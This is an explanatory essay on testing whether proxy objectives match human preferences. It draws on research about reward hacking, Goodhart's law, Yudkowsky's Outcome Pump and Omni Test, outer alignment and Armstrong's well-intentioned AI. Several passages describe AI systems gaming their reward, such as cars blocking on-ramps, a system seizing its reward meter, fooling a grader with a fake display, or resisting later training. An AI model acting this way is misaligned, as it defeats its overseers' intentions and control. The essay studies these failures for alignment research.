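# Testing whether a proxy objective matches human preferences

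## What it means for a proxy to match what people want

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable score that stands in for something people want but cannot easily measure. Schools use test marks as a proxy for education, people use step counts as a proxy for health, and governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare. Neth lists cases like these in *Against Proxy Optimization* and explains that value is complex and hard to measure, so people measure something simpler. Using a proxy is often sensible. It becomes a problem when a person or machine tries to raise the score, because the score can then rise while the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse.

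A proxy score stands in for the true objective, which is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can write it down. Testing a proxy means checking whether it matches that objective. "Match" has several meanings, and a proxy can pass under one and fail badly under another.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, imagine a household robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose it earns 1 point for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. This scoring rule is a reward function, which gives a number to each step of the robot's behaviour. A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, such as a morning's cleaning, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen gives a return of 4. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, in this case which rooms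 to clean. Where chance plays a part, one policy can produce many trajectories, so researchers rate the policy by its average return.

Engineers write some reward functions by hand and learn others, called reward models, from people's judgements, usually comparisons of two outputs. Both kinds are normally proxies for what people want.

Now suppose the owner values the three rooms equally, at 1 point each, but the robot's reward function covers only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns the robot 1 point, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns it 0, so the owner gets one clean room instead of two. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve, or harms, the true objective. If the reward function covers both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never ranks a worse outcome for the owner above a better one. But the robot can still collect its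 full return while leaving the kitchen dirty, so it is not obvious whether that proxy matches what the owner wants.

### Four senses of "match"

In the strictest sense, a proxy matches what people want if policies that are better for people always score higher and equally good policies score the same. Skalse and colleagues call two such reward functions equivalent. They also define a weaker relation, in which two reward functions are "unhackable" if they never put two policies in strictly opposite orders. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is unhackable but not equivalent, since a two-room round can score as much as a three-room round. Even unhackable proxies are rare, and there are hardly any over the full set of possible policies.

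Designers usually pick a proxy because it agrees with what they want in the behaviour they have seen or can picture. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this practice by requiring a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that a "base policy" produces. The reference distribution is therefore the ordinary behaviour in which people have seen the proxy match their preferences. In one of the paper's simulations, a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but the correlation doesn't limit how far the proxy and the true objective may diverge in situations that typical driving never reaches.

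A proxy can also match the true objective by having the same best behaviour. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a guarantee of this kind called policy invariance. Designers often add extra rewards as hints, for instance for staying near the centre of the lane, and policy invariance holds when the set of optimal policies is the same with and without them. But two objectives with the same optimal policies can disagree to any extent about how to rank the other policies. This is a weakness in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, training often stops at a policy that is not optimal even by the proxy.

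The last and most practical sense is that raising the proxy leaves people better off than they are now. Laidlaw and colleagues use this sense to define reward hacking. A policy optimised for the proxy hacks it if its true return falls below that of the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

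Neth compares the outcome with "now", meaning the state of the world at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare it with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system, which they call the baseline value. These comparisons can give different results because people keep improving things on their own, so a system might leave them better off than today but worse off than they would have been without it. For most purposes the comparison with no deployment seems the right one, but it is harder to make because it requires estimating events that never took place.

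Marklund and colleagues also separate harm from catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but that is not a catastrophe. To measure how catastrophic an outcome is, they add a second reference point, the "orthogonal value". This is roughly the value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with anyone's preferences, such as a carefully built city in the game Minecraft giving way to random blocks. The degree of catastrophe is how far the system has fallen from the baseline toward the orthogonal value, as a fraction of the distance between them. In their small grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a system that achieves 3.9 has lost about half of the baseline value.

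### Five behaviours

An example small enough to check by hand shows that a proxy can match what people want in some of the four senses but not in others. In this example, a system can behave in five ways, A to E. A to D are ordinary, and nobody has tried E.

| Behaviour | Proxy score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 10 | −5 |

On A to D the correlation is exactly 1, so a tester who collected data only on ordinary behaviour would see no problem. Yet E has the highest score and is the worst of the five. The rankings disagree on all four pairs that contain E, out of ten pairs in total, and the correlation across all five behaviours with equal weight is −0.8. A little data on E might not give the tester much warning. If E made up one case in a thousand, and the other four shared the rest equally, the correlation would still be about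 0.91.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the gap in value between the best available outcome and the one that maximising the proxy produces, here 4 − (−5) = 9. Actual proxy loss compares that second outcome with the present state instead, so for people who now live with B it is 2 − (−5) = 7.

Small changes to the table show how the remaining senses of matching differ. If people value E at 3 instead of −5, the proxy still has the wrong optimum, with an ideal loss of 1, but people who start from B end up 1 point better off. If people instead value E at 10, and the proxy scores A to D in reverse, as 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation on ordinary behaviour is −1. Any sensible tester would reject the proxy, but a system that maximised it completely would do exactly what people want. In a list of whole behaviours like this one, only an identical ranking guarantees the other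 three kinds of match. A shared optimum also guarantees improvement, but only for a system that reaches it.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern as in the original table when they simulated traffic. Autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the vehicles behind the blockade waited indefinitely. True reward, in thousands, fell from −2.28 under the base policy to −57.38, while cars trained directly on commute time reached −0.93. Human drivers hardly ever block a ramp indefinitely, which is behaviour E in the table, so the data on human driving could not provide evidence against the proxy.

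### How optimisation breaks the link

This problem is generally known as Goodhart's law, after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as occurring when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. The extent of the collapse depends on optimisation pressure, or how hard a system searches for behaviour that scores highly on the proxy. Building on an earlier essay by Garrabrant, they distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, each of which raises a different question for testers.

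Regressional effects come from error in the proxy. Suppose a school admits the applicants with the highest exam marks, and a mark is ability plus luck on the day. The top scorers then tend to be both able and lucky. If ability and luck both follow a normal distribution around zero with equal spread, an applicant who scores 4 has an expected ability of only 2. The school should still prefer that applicant to one who scores 3, whose expected ability is 1.5. High scorers are less able on average than their marks suggest, but the marks still rank applicants correctly by expected ability. The tester has to ask how much of a very high score is likely to be error and how large the errors can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that if extreme errors are common enough relative to real differences in the goal, selecting harder on the proxy becomes useless and then harmful.

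With extremal effects, the relationship holds in the ordinary range but changes outside it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example in which a user tells an AI agent that writes software to maximise test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Under normal effort, more coverage means better checking. Under hard optimisation, the agent writes tests that pass trivially because they run the code without checking its logic. The question for extremal effects is whether anyone has ever observed behaviour like that which scores highest, and no one had for E or for the blocked on-ramps.

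A teacher who alters the grades in the register raises the average without teaching students anything. This is a causal effect, meaning that the intervention changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. A tester should therefore look for the easiest way to raise the score and check whether it works by producing what people want. Causal effects can occur even when people are well informed. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses a good model of wind speed to site windmills but builds so many that they slow the wind.

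Adversarial effects occur only when there is a second party with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people began to breed cobras for the money. The tester must find out who gains when the score goes up, whether they know the scoring rule, and what they can do to raise the score. The second party can also be an AI system whose goals differ from its designers'.

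The boundaries between the four kinds are not sharp. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* classes trivially passing tests as an extremal effect, but a few lines later it uses an agent's hollow unit tests as an example of a causal one. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the kinds often occur together. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) objects that their scheme separates cases without fully formalising the problem, and *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that the regressional kind is Goodhart's law. Neither objection matters much to a tester, who can use the four kinds as a list of things to look for even if they overlap or leave some cases out.

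### Whose preferences

So far, a single column of numbers has represented what people want. In the simplest case, one user gives one instruction, and its words are already a proxy for what the user meant. Following the instruction "make it fast" usually goes along with good engineering, but an agent that pursues speed to the extreme can produce fast code that nobody can maintain.

Most systems affect more than one person. For autonomous driving, Knox and colleagues count passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists, residents and the wider public among the stakeholders, and note that the right weights for them may differ from region to region. The weights can decide whether a proxy matches. Suppose that E in the table is worth −5 to the passengers of a fleet of cars and 12 to its owner, and that both agree on the values of A to D. With equal weights, E is worth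 3.5, which is less than D, so the proxy has the wrong optimum. If the owner gets two thirds of the weight, E is worth about 6.3, and the same proxy ranks all five behaviours correctly. No measurement can determine which weights are right, so a tester has to fix them, or at least state them, before the test begins.

A single person's preferences can also conflict. Someone who watches videos until two every morning and regrets it every day is making choices that go against their own considered judgement. A proxy that counts viewing time matches the choices but not the judgement. Reward models face the same problem because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes, the feedback behind them may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. Marklund and colleagues assume that people could in principle specify their own preferences if they had enough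 time, which makes considered judgement the standard. That assumption is convenient for theory, but it is less clear that every person would arrive at one stable answer, however long they had.

It is difficult to test a proxy against the true objective because a tester who could measure the true objective could have the system pursue it directly and would not need a proxy. Simulations avoid this problem by stipulating a true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues had no true reward to stipulate in their work with language models, so they used a larger reward model in place of the true objective and a smaller one as the proxy. They found that with enough optimisation pressure a system could hack the larger model as well. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure the degree to which an objective conforms to stakeholders' interests, and had found none by 2021.

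People usually can't measure the true objective, but they can judge one outcome or say which of two they prefer. That can be enough to reject a proxy. One question about E would show that the score in the table is dangerous, even without the rest of the right-hand column, but someone has to think of E before the system finds it.

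## Imagining the proxy maximised without limit

The oldest way to look for a behaviour like E is a thought experiment. The tester states the proxy literally, leaving out anything its designer meant but did not write down. They then imagine a system that can bring about any outcome, work out which outcome would score highest, and ask whether anyone would want it. Nobody has to build or train anything, so a designer can do this on the first day of a project.

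Suppose step counts are used as a proxy for health. The proxy is literally the number on a pedometer's display at midnight. The surest way to get a very high number is to strap the pedometer to a machine that shakes it all day, or to rewrite the number in its memory. Neither makes anyone healthier, so the proxy fails the test. It can still work well for people who simply go for longer walks, because the test concerns only the outcomes that score highest on the proxy.

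### A wish and its patches

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, told a well-known version of the thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you cannot go in after her because you use a wheelchair. You have a device called an Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. You can set a different reset probability for each outcome, so that the ones you rate highly are more likely to remain.

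The pump has no mind and does not take instructions in English, so you pick out your mother's body with a photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. Distance is now the proxy for rescue. The gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air, quickly moving her away from the centre, which satisfies the proxy without rescuing her.

You could patch the wish by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. Your mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky stops patching at about this point, but he then lists other things you would care about, and each can serve as the next patch.

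| Patch added to "far from the centre of the building" | Outcome that still gets through |
|---|---|
| None | The gas main explodes and throws her body clear |
| The building must not explode | She falls from a window and breaks her neck |
| She must be alive | She gets out with terrible burns |
| She must be physically unharmed | A monster seizes her and carries her out, leaving her traumatised |
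| She must not be traumatised | A wormhole drops her on a desert island, far from everyone she knows |
| She must be able to see her family | Another person dies in her place |

The later patches are harder to write because they involve trade-offs. Yudkowsky asks whether you would accept the death of the family dog, or of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. A list of forbidden events can't settle questions like these. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

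Patches tend to fail because of a general problem that alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that when a designer penalises the highest-scoring plan, the next best plan may be the most similar one that escapes the penalty. Suppose programmers tell a system to produce happiness, notice that it plans to give people heroin, and deduct points for heroin. Any other drug with the same effect still scores as well as heroin did before the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably scored highly before it was penalised, so similar behaviours probably do too.

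The Outcome Pump has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button. The pump resets any future in which the user presses the button, which should rule out whatever the user would regret. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach it. The button not being pressed was a proxy for nobody having reason to press it, and it failed in the same way as the distance proxy.

Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds. Some share the wisher's values, so the wisher can safely ask them to do whatever they should wish for. Others are too weak or dim to matter much. For the rest, including the Outcome Pump, no wish is safe. In a 2024 note, he stresses that the story is about how much information it takes to specify human values, and that he never meant it to show that an AI could not understand them. A system might know that nobody wants the explosion, but if it maximises distance,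 that knowledge does not change what it does.

However, the explosion depends on how strongly the pump favours some outcomes over others, as well as on the wording of the wish. Yudkowsky explains that if the pump resets 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails, even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In effect, the pump multiplies each outcome's ordinary chance by its chance of escaping a reset. Suppose that, without the pump, a firefighter has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing your mother out, and the gas main has a 1 in a million chance of throwing her out. If your setting favours the greater distance by ten to one, rescue is still 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than rescue only when the setting favours it by more than 100,000 to one.

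On these numbers, a gentler version of the same wish would probably have saved her. The thought experiment leaves out how likely each outcome ordinarily is, because a system that maximises without limit brings about the top-scoring outcome however unlikely it was at the start. It therefore tests the proxy under the greatest possible optimisation pressure. No real system will meet that condition, so it is fair to ask why the test matters.

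### The Omni Test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky proposes a rule for designers called the Omni Test. Designers should suppose that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can directly bring about any outcome. The AI should remain aligned in that situation, or at least avoid catastrophe or fail safely. If designers predict that it would do something destructive, they should treat that as a bug, even if they never expect the AI to have such power.

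His argument rests on a comparison with rocket software. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and make a rocket's engines explode. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, the engineers would conclude that the code handles some general case wrongly and that the alignment merely exposed it. Similarly, unlimited power would expose a flaw the AI already had. If the AI would harm people given the chance, then its designers have built something that searches for harmful options, and they are relying on it to find none.

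The Omni Test applies to a whole system, so a system with a poor proxy can still pass it. Yudkowsky describes an AI whose programmers watch for sudden gains in power and press a pause button when they see one. This design fails the test because it assumes the programmers can react to any gain in time. An AI that itself detects an unapproved gain and stops does not need that assumption. Yudkowsky would also have designers list the plans they permit rather than the ones they forbid. An Outcome Pump built this way might allow only a firefighter leading your mother down the stairs. If that were too improbable, the pump would break down without saving her, but it would not blow up the building.

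Estimates of what an AI can actually do are still useful in this scheme as a second line of defence. For example, designers might put the hardware inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case an AI designed not to seek outside contact seeks it anyway.

The rocket comparison is persuasive, but engineers often rely on limits. They design a bridge for roughly the load they expect, plus a margin, and don't consider it a flaw that the bridge would collapse under an unlimited load. In the discussion under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an online copy of the same article, a commenter makes a related objection about AI systems with many parts. One part might become omniscient while the others do not, but the commenter doubts that large gaps between them would develop unnoticed, and thinks designers can say fairly precisely how small a gap is small enough. Someone replies that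 the system should detect a dangerous gap and shut down safely. Another participant then points out that the commenter had argued that such a gap was unlikely, not that it would be safe.

I think the disagreement comes down to whether designers can state a limit and be confident that it will hold.

Engineers can usually put an upper bound on the load a bridge will carry. It is harder to bound the power of an AI whose abilities grow during training, or whose owners later give it new tools, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can do so confidently for an advanced system. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* argues that being happy to give an AI more or less arbitrary power is the wrong standard to focus on. It gives more weight to the narrower goal of avoiding an AI takeover that flagrantly violates human intentions and interests.

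### "Outer aligned at optimum"

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made the thought experiment more precise. He framed it in terms of a loss function, a score that training lowers, just as it raises a reward. A loss function is "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that achieves the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what people want. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner quotes a later wording that specifies perfect optimisation and unlimited data.

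The word "every" makes this definition stricter than looking for a single best outcome. The household robot's reward, which covers only the attic and the bedroom, fails Hubinger's definition because some of the top-scoring policies leave the kitchen dirty. A tester who pictured only a top-scoring policy that leaves the whole house spotless would pass the proxy. The word "trying" makes the definition more lenient, because a policy that makes honest mistakes can still meet it.

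Training rarely reaches the lowest possible loss, but Hubinger argues that a guarantee about the optimum still matters because it makes Goodhart effects less likely as systems improve. He says it almost entirely rules out extremal and causal effects, because the link between score and goal is known to hold at the extreme. He accepts that regressional and adversarial effects can still appear before a system reaches the optimum. The guarantee is therefore of limited use for a system that stops well short of it.

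The definition is easiest to apply when the tester can describe perfect performance. Suppose a model learns to imitate the answers a person would give with the model's help. Perfect imitation amounts to a large tree of people consulting one another, and a tester can reason about what those people would do. If the model instead learns to win a person's approval, or to win debates in front of a human judge, nobody knows what perfect performance looks like. It might include false arguments that are very hard to rebut.

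Small choices in the definition can also determine whether anything counts as outer aligned. If a loss function depends only on a model's answers, then for any perfect model there is another that gives the same answers and does something harmful on the side. Both have perfect loss, so no such loss function counts as outer aligned. Hubinger responds by counting every channel through which a model can affect the world as part of its output. *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* deals with a similar problem for systems that only make predictions. If a perfect predictor must allow for the possibility that it is in a simulation, then almost nothing is outer aligned. The article rejects this as a bad definition and instead assumes that an optimal predictor knows whether it is in a simulation.

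### Outcomes the tester does not think of

Even with an exact definition, someone still has to find the outcome that scores highest. Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how this goes wrong. A programmer considers some policies, finds that policy x has the highest proxy score, U, and also a high value to people, V, and concludes that maximising U is a good idea. But the AI searches a larger set, which contains a policy y with a higher U than x and a much lower V. Among the behaviours A to E, a programmer who considers only A to D makes this mistake, with D as x and E as y.

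Yudkowsky's example comes from a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing sensory data, meaning how much shorter it can make its description of what it has observed. Schmidhuber expected this to lead to science and art, since a good theory compresses many observations into a few laws. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could instead build a device that encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Before the key is revealed, a million encrypted bits look random and take about a million bits to describe. Afterwards, the key and a short rule are enough to describe them. The AI gains almost a million bits of compression without learning anything about the universe, and it can repeat the process indefinitely.

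People may miss such options because they search for plans they would consider themselves. A human rescuer wouldn't think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky describes the same mistake in biology. Some early biologists claimed that selection for small subpopulations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When researchers enforced that kind of selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

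A failure on this test is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass. One terrible outcome that outscores every good one shows that the proxy is unsafe to maximise. A pass shows only that nobody thought of such an outcome, and it is weaker evidence the further the system can search beyond what the tester considered. Testers can search harder, for instance by imagining themselves in the system's place, as Stuart Armstrong asks his readers to do. However, they cannot know when they have searched enough.

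### When nearly everything fails

The test also has the opposite problem, which is that hardly any proxy passes. Turner argues that no outer-aligned objective is known for any real-world task. Researchers have tried and failed to specify objectives for tasks as modest as making diamonds, or duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else.

Turner also argues that no physical score can pass if the system has enough freedom to act. Something in the world has to produce the number, and a sufficiently capable system can tamper with it. Penalties for tampering don't help much. Suppose a meter awards 10 points for an honest day's work and deducts 1,000 points on any day when it detects interference. A system that seizes the meter on the first day of the year takes the penalty once and can then set the meter to a million points a day for the other 364 days. Its average for the year is about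 997,000 points a day, against 10 for honest work.

This makes the test a poor guide to choosing between two proxies. In the traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a designer could reward either average speed or short commutes. Both fail under unlimited power, since a system could reduce commuting time to zero by preventing anyone from going to work. But the cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps and did far worse than those trained on commute time.

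Turner imagines a defender of the test replying that there are degrees of safety, and that one imperfect objective can be harder to exploit than another. He answers that these degrees are irrelevant in the limit, where strong enough optimisation finds every imperfection. That seems right, but it is a reason to relax the limit when comparing proxies. A tester can ask which outcome would score highest if the cars could only steer, accelerate and brake, and the two proxies then get different verdicts. However, the answer now depends on an estimate of what the system can do, and the Omni Test was meant to avoid that kind of assumption.

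### Does a training signal have to survive perfect optimisation?

Turner's main objection is that the test often examines the wrong thing. The test makes sense if designers plan to write a score that captures what people want, then train an AI on it so that the AI cares only about that score. Such an AI would look for errors in the score, so the score would have to be free of them. But Turner denies that training has to work this way, or that it usually does.

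On his account, a reward changes a network by strengthening the computations that led to the rewarded action. He compares the loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. "Front paws off the ground" would be an absurd goal to maximise without limit, because a harness that kept the dog permanently in the air would satisfy it. The treats still work, because they move the dog toward the behaviour the trainer wants.

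Turner's most important evidence comes from humans. The brain has reward circuitry, and he cites a 1986 medical report about a woman who could stimulate part of her brain through an electrode. She did so for days on end, neglecting her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that adjusted the current. The circuitry therefore fails the test badly. Yet people who grow up with it come to care about their families and friends, and a soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save others. Turner infers that good values can grow out of a signal that nobody should maximise. He estimates that this evidence is worth roughly one bit, which would double the odds of his view relative to the alternative. A modest estimate is appropriate because a brain and an artificial network may learn quite differently.

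Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose views Turner discusses, clarified that a reward need not capture human interests exactly, but should correlate with them in the states that the system can reach, closely enough that the system cannot predict where the two diverge. This is a much weaker requirement than matching human interests even when the reward is maximised without limit, but it does rule out a reward with an exploit that the system can find.

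Hubinger holds a similar position, according to Turner's reconstruction in a dialogue that Hubinger endorsed as reasonable. In one example, a person watches an AI through a window and presses a reward button when it reaches a gold coin. The AI could in principle fool that person with a fake display. This weakness never matters if training produces an AI that simply wants gold coins. But in practice the trainer probably has to give enough further rewards to rule out an AI that also wants silver coins, and may have to discourage deception during training. Inputs that fool the grader are then a real concern.

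Accepting the chisel comparison could also make someone more worried. If the score does not determine what goals a system learns, designers have less control over the result than they thought, and even a flawless score would not be enough. Turner agrees that the central problem is predicting how rewards shape a network, and he does not claim to have solved it.

Which side is more plausible depends on how a system uses its score. Some systems search for options that score well on the proxy while they are running. A planner may score thousands of plans and carry out the highest-scoring one, or a program may generate many answers and keep the one that a reward model rates highest. These systems output the top-scoring candidate, so imagining the maximum is a sensible test, and it becomes more relevant as the search widens. Turner himself objects to building systems that run a powerful search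 against a grader, which amounts to agreeing that the search would find options the grader wrongly rates highly.

Turner's objection is stronger for a system that learns from a limited course of rewards and then acts without using the score. Such a system is shaped by the actions the trainer rewarded, and a harmful outcome that never came up in training has not been reinforced. Games such as chess are consistent with both views. Turner accepts rewarding a program simply for winning, because the board is fully visible and the rules define a win exactly. If the program can only make legal moves, even maximising wins without limit is harmless. The same is not true of a robot playing at a real table, which could also bribe its opponent.

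The difficult cases are systems that train for a long time in a rich environment. The cars blocked the on-ramps because training happened to produce a behaviour that scored well and then reinforced it. This required neither unlimited power nor a desire for a high average speed. For such systems, a tester should worry more about the highest-scoring outcome that training might produce than about the highest-scoring outcome in the universe. Turner adds that the early and middle stages of training matter most, because a very capable AI that did not want to change could prevent later rewards from affecting it.

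## Imagining oneself as the system that pursues the proxy

In a self-imagination test, the tester imagines having only the system's information and possible actions, and asks how they would pursue the proxy. Most people have some practice at this because they have had to meet targets at work. For example, someone who has answered phones for a company that pays by the number of calls closed will soon think of hanging up on difficult callers.

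The tester finds different problems depending on what they imagine wanting. Imagining that they care only about the score is a good way to find loopholes. For example, a phone worker with that motive would hang up on callers. The tester can also imagine meaning well but knowing only the proxy, which is a good way to find out what information is missing. A well-meaning phone worker would wonder whether a call counts as closed when the caller gives up, and realise that nobody has explained what the calls are for.

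### Wanting only the score

Someone who reads a goal literally and cares about nothing else could filter spam by shutting down the whole internet, or cure a patient's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017).

A tester could find the same outcomes by imagining the proxy maximised without limit. Imagining oneself as the system is more useful when the tester also accepts the limits on what the system can do. For example, a tester who imagines sitting in one of the autonomous cars rewarded for average speed, with only a steering wheel and pedals, has a fair chance of thinking of parking across the on-ramp.

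However, testers' own manners can keep them from noticing loopholes. A considerate driver may never think of blocking a ramp, so a group of people competing to find the worst loophole would probably do better than one conscientious designer.

### Dumbbells and arms

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, worked out the well-meaning version of the exercise in a series of four essays. In *If I were a well-intentioned AI*, Armstrong (2020) imagined being an AI that knew its goal was a proxy, knew about Goodhart effects, wanted to serve the true objective and lacked only information. A proxy can lead to harm because a system does not know what people want or because it does not care, and Armstrong's exercise studies only the first cause.

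His first example is an image classifier described in Google Research's *Inceptionism* (2015). Engineers checked what the neural network had learned by having it generate pictures of the things it was supposed to recognise. Its pictures of dumbbells also included a weightlifter's muscular arm, probably because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. The labels on those photographs fitted "dumbbell" and "dumbbell with arm" equally well.

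Armstrong imagines being this classifier and suspecting that something is wrong. He treats the labelled photographs as evidence about the category people had in mind, instead of as its definition. He takes this idea from the paper *Inverse Reward Design*. He then asks which features set the dumbbell photographs apart and finds two, "metal with knobs" and "flexed arms", which he scores separately from then on.

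An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose typical training photographs score 0.9 for both the arm and the metal, and the original network averages the two scores. A photograph of a bare arm might score 1.0 for the arm and 0.1 for the metal. The average is 0.55, which could be higher than the score for every other label. But someone who looks at the two scores separately will notice that no training photograph had that combination.

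If his only labels are "dumbbell" and "spaceship", he should answer "dumbbell" and attach a warning, since an arm is much closer to the dumbbell photographs than to the spaceships. If he can answer "don't know", he does. If he can ask his programmers a question, he asks which of the two features they meant. He would also let them decide how cautious he should be, because they know how much damage his errors could do.

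Adversarial examples are harder for him. These are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, such as a photograph of a panda with carefully chosen noise that makes the network classify it as a gibbon. Armstrong could run such attacks on himself and learn to recognise the traces they leave, such as an unusually high score for one label. He could also randomise his defences in case the attacker knows how they work. But he still can't tell on his own that the altered picture doesn't show a gibbon, because for all he knows, people can see the noise and use it to tell gibbons from pandas. He needs them to show him which pictures they regard as practically the same.

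### A maze without a red door

A classifier only labels the inputs it receives, whereas a system that acts can create situations unlike any in its training. In *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, Armstrong (2020) imagines that he has learned to go through a maze to a red door. The door was the only red thing in the maze, and each training run ended when he reached it. He is now in a maze with a blue door and a red window.

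His training fits at least six reward functions. People may have wanted him to reach a red door, any door or any red object. In each case they may have wanted him to get there once, or to spend as many turns there as possible. He thinks staying is the less likely goal, but he cannot rule it out because his runs always ended when he arrived.

The new maze has no red doors, so he can ignore the two reward functions that mention them. He visits both the blue door and the red window, in an order that depends on the layout and on which seems more likely to be rewarded. If the run continues after both visits, the rewards for a single visit no longer matter, because he has either collected them or was wrong about them. Only the rewards for staying remain, so he should spend the rest of the run beside the door or the window, whichever is more likely to earn one.

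He would much rather ask than do that forever. He says he would give up turns to get the answer, and that the number depends on how likely the remaining possibilities are. Suppose 100 turns remain and he gives the door a 60% chance and the window 40%. Ignoring walking time, he earns 60 points on average by standing by the door. If he knew the answer he would earn 100, so it is worth giving up as many as 40 turns to find out. If he were already 99% sure of the door, it would be worth giving up only one.

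Armstrong sums up his position as "well-intentioned, but not well-informed". His designers could have informed him with just two training mazes, one with a blue door and one in which the run continued after he arrived. A tester can find gaps like these before training by listing the reward functions that the planned examples would not rule out.

### Scalpel, laser or acid

In the third essay, the AI has much more power. Armstrong imagines having to cure cancer after watching surgeons cut out growths. For each operation, he saw a score that roughly reflected how many cancerous cells remained in the patient. He can now cut out growths with a scalpel, remove them far more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid.

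The scalpel is the safe choice. With it, he would be imitating the surgeons, and because he has their scores he could imitate the best of them, but he could not do much better than they did. The laser and the acid both remove more cancer, and both are unlike anything in his examples, so he cannot tell from the score or the novelty of the method which one to avoid.

He therefore looks at what happened to the patients afterwards, and finds features that tend to go with a high score.

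| Feature of high-scoring operations | Why it might go with success | Do people want it? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient survives the operation | Good surgeons remove the growth and keep the patient alive | Yes |
| The patient lives for some years | The cancer is less likely to return | Yes |
| The patient thanks the surgeon | Patients are grateful for good news | Not especially |
| The patient pays more tax | They live longer, so they pay for longer | Not especially |
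| The patient complains about pain | Patients whose operations failed have other things to complain about | No |
| The patient is more prone to dementia | They live long enough to develop it | No |

Armstrong's rule is to raise the score while keeping these features about as common as they were after the surgeons' best operations. This rules out acid, because the patients would die and so could not thank anyone or pay tax. It allows laser surgery, which leaves most of the features about as common as before.

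The rule works even if nothing in the system marks death as bad. The system only has to record that patients usually survive high-scoring operations and detect that acid would change this. But the rule preserves good and bad features alike. If Armstrong followed it strictly, he would cause his patients some unnecessary pain and make sure that their risk of dementia did not fall. He would also prod them to thank him and to fill in their tax returns.

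He must also decide how much change to tolerate. Even a laser changes something, perhaps the shape of the scar or the length of the operation, so if he tolerates no change he has to go back to the scalpel. He thinks this limit is easier to set well than the equivalent one for quantilisers, which optimise a proxy only up to a point, because people can tell him which features matter.

So he wants to know which features people value and which they would happily lose. He especially wants descriptions of operations better than any he has seen, such as one that leaves no cancer, causes no pain, costs little and gets the patient home quickly. From these he can learn that it is fine for complaints about pain to disappear.

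Armstrong would still not maximise the features that people approve of. "Not in pain" normally goes with a good life, but it also describes a patient who is happily drugged every waking moment. He would reduce pain only until the other signs of a good life began to disappear.

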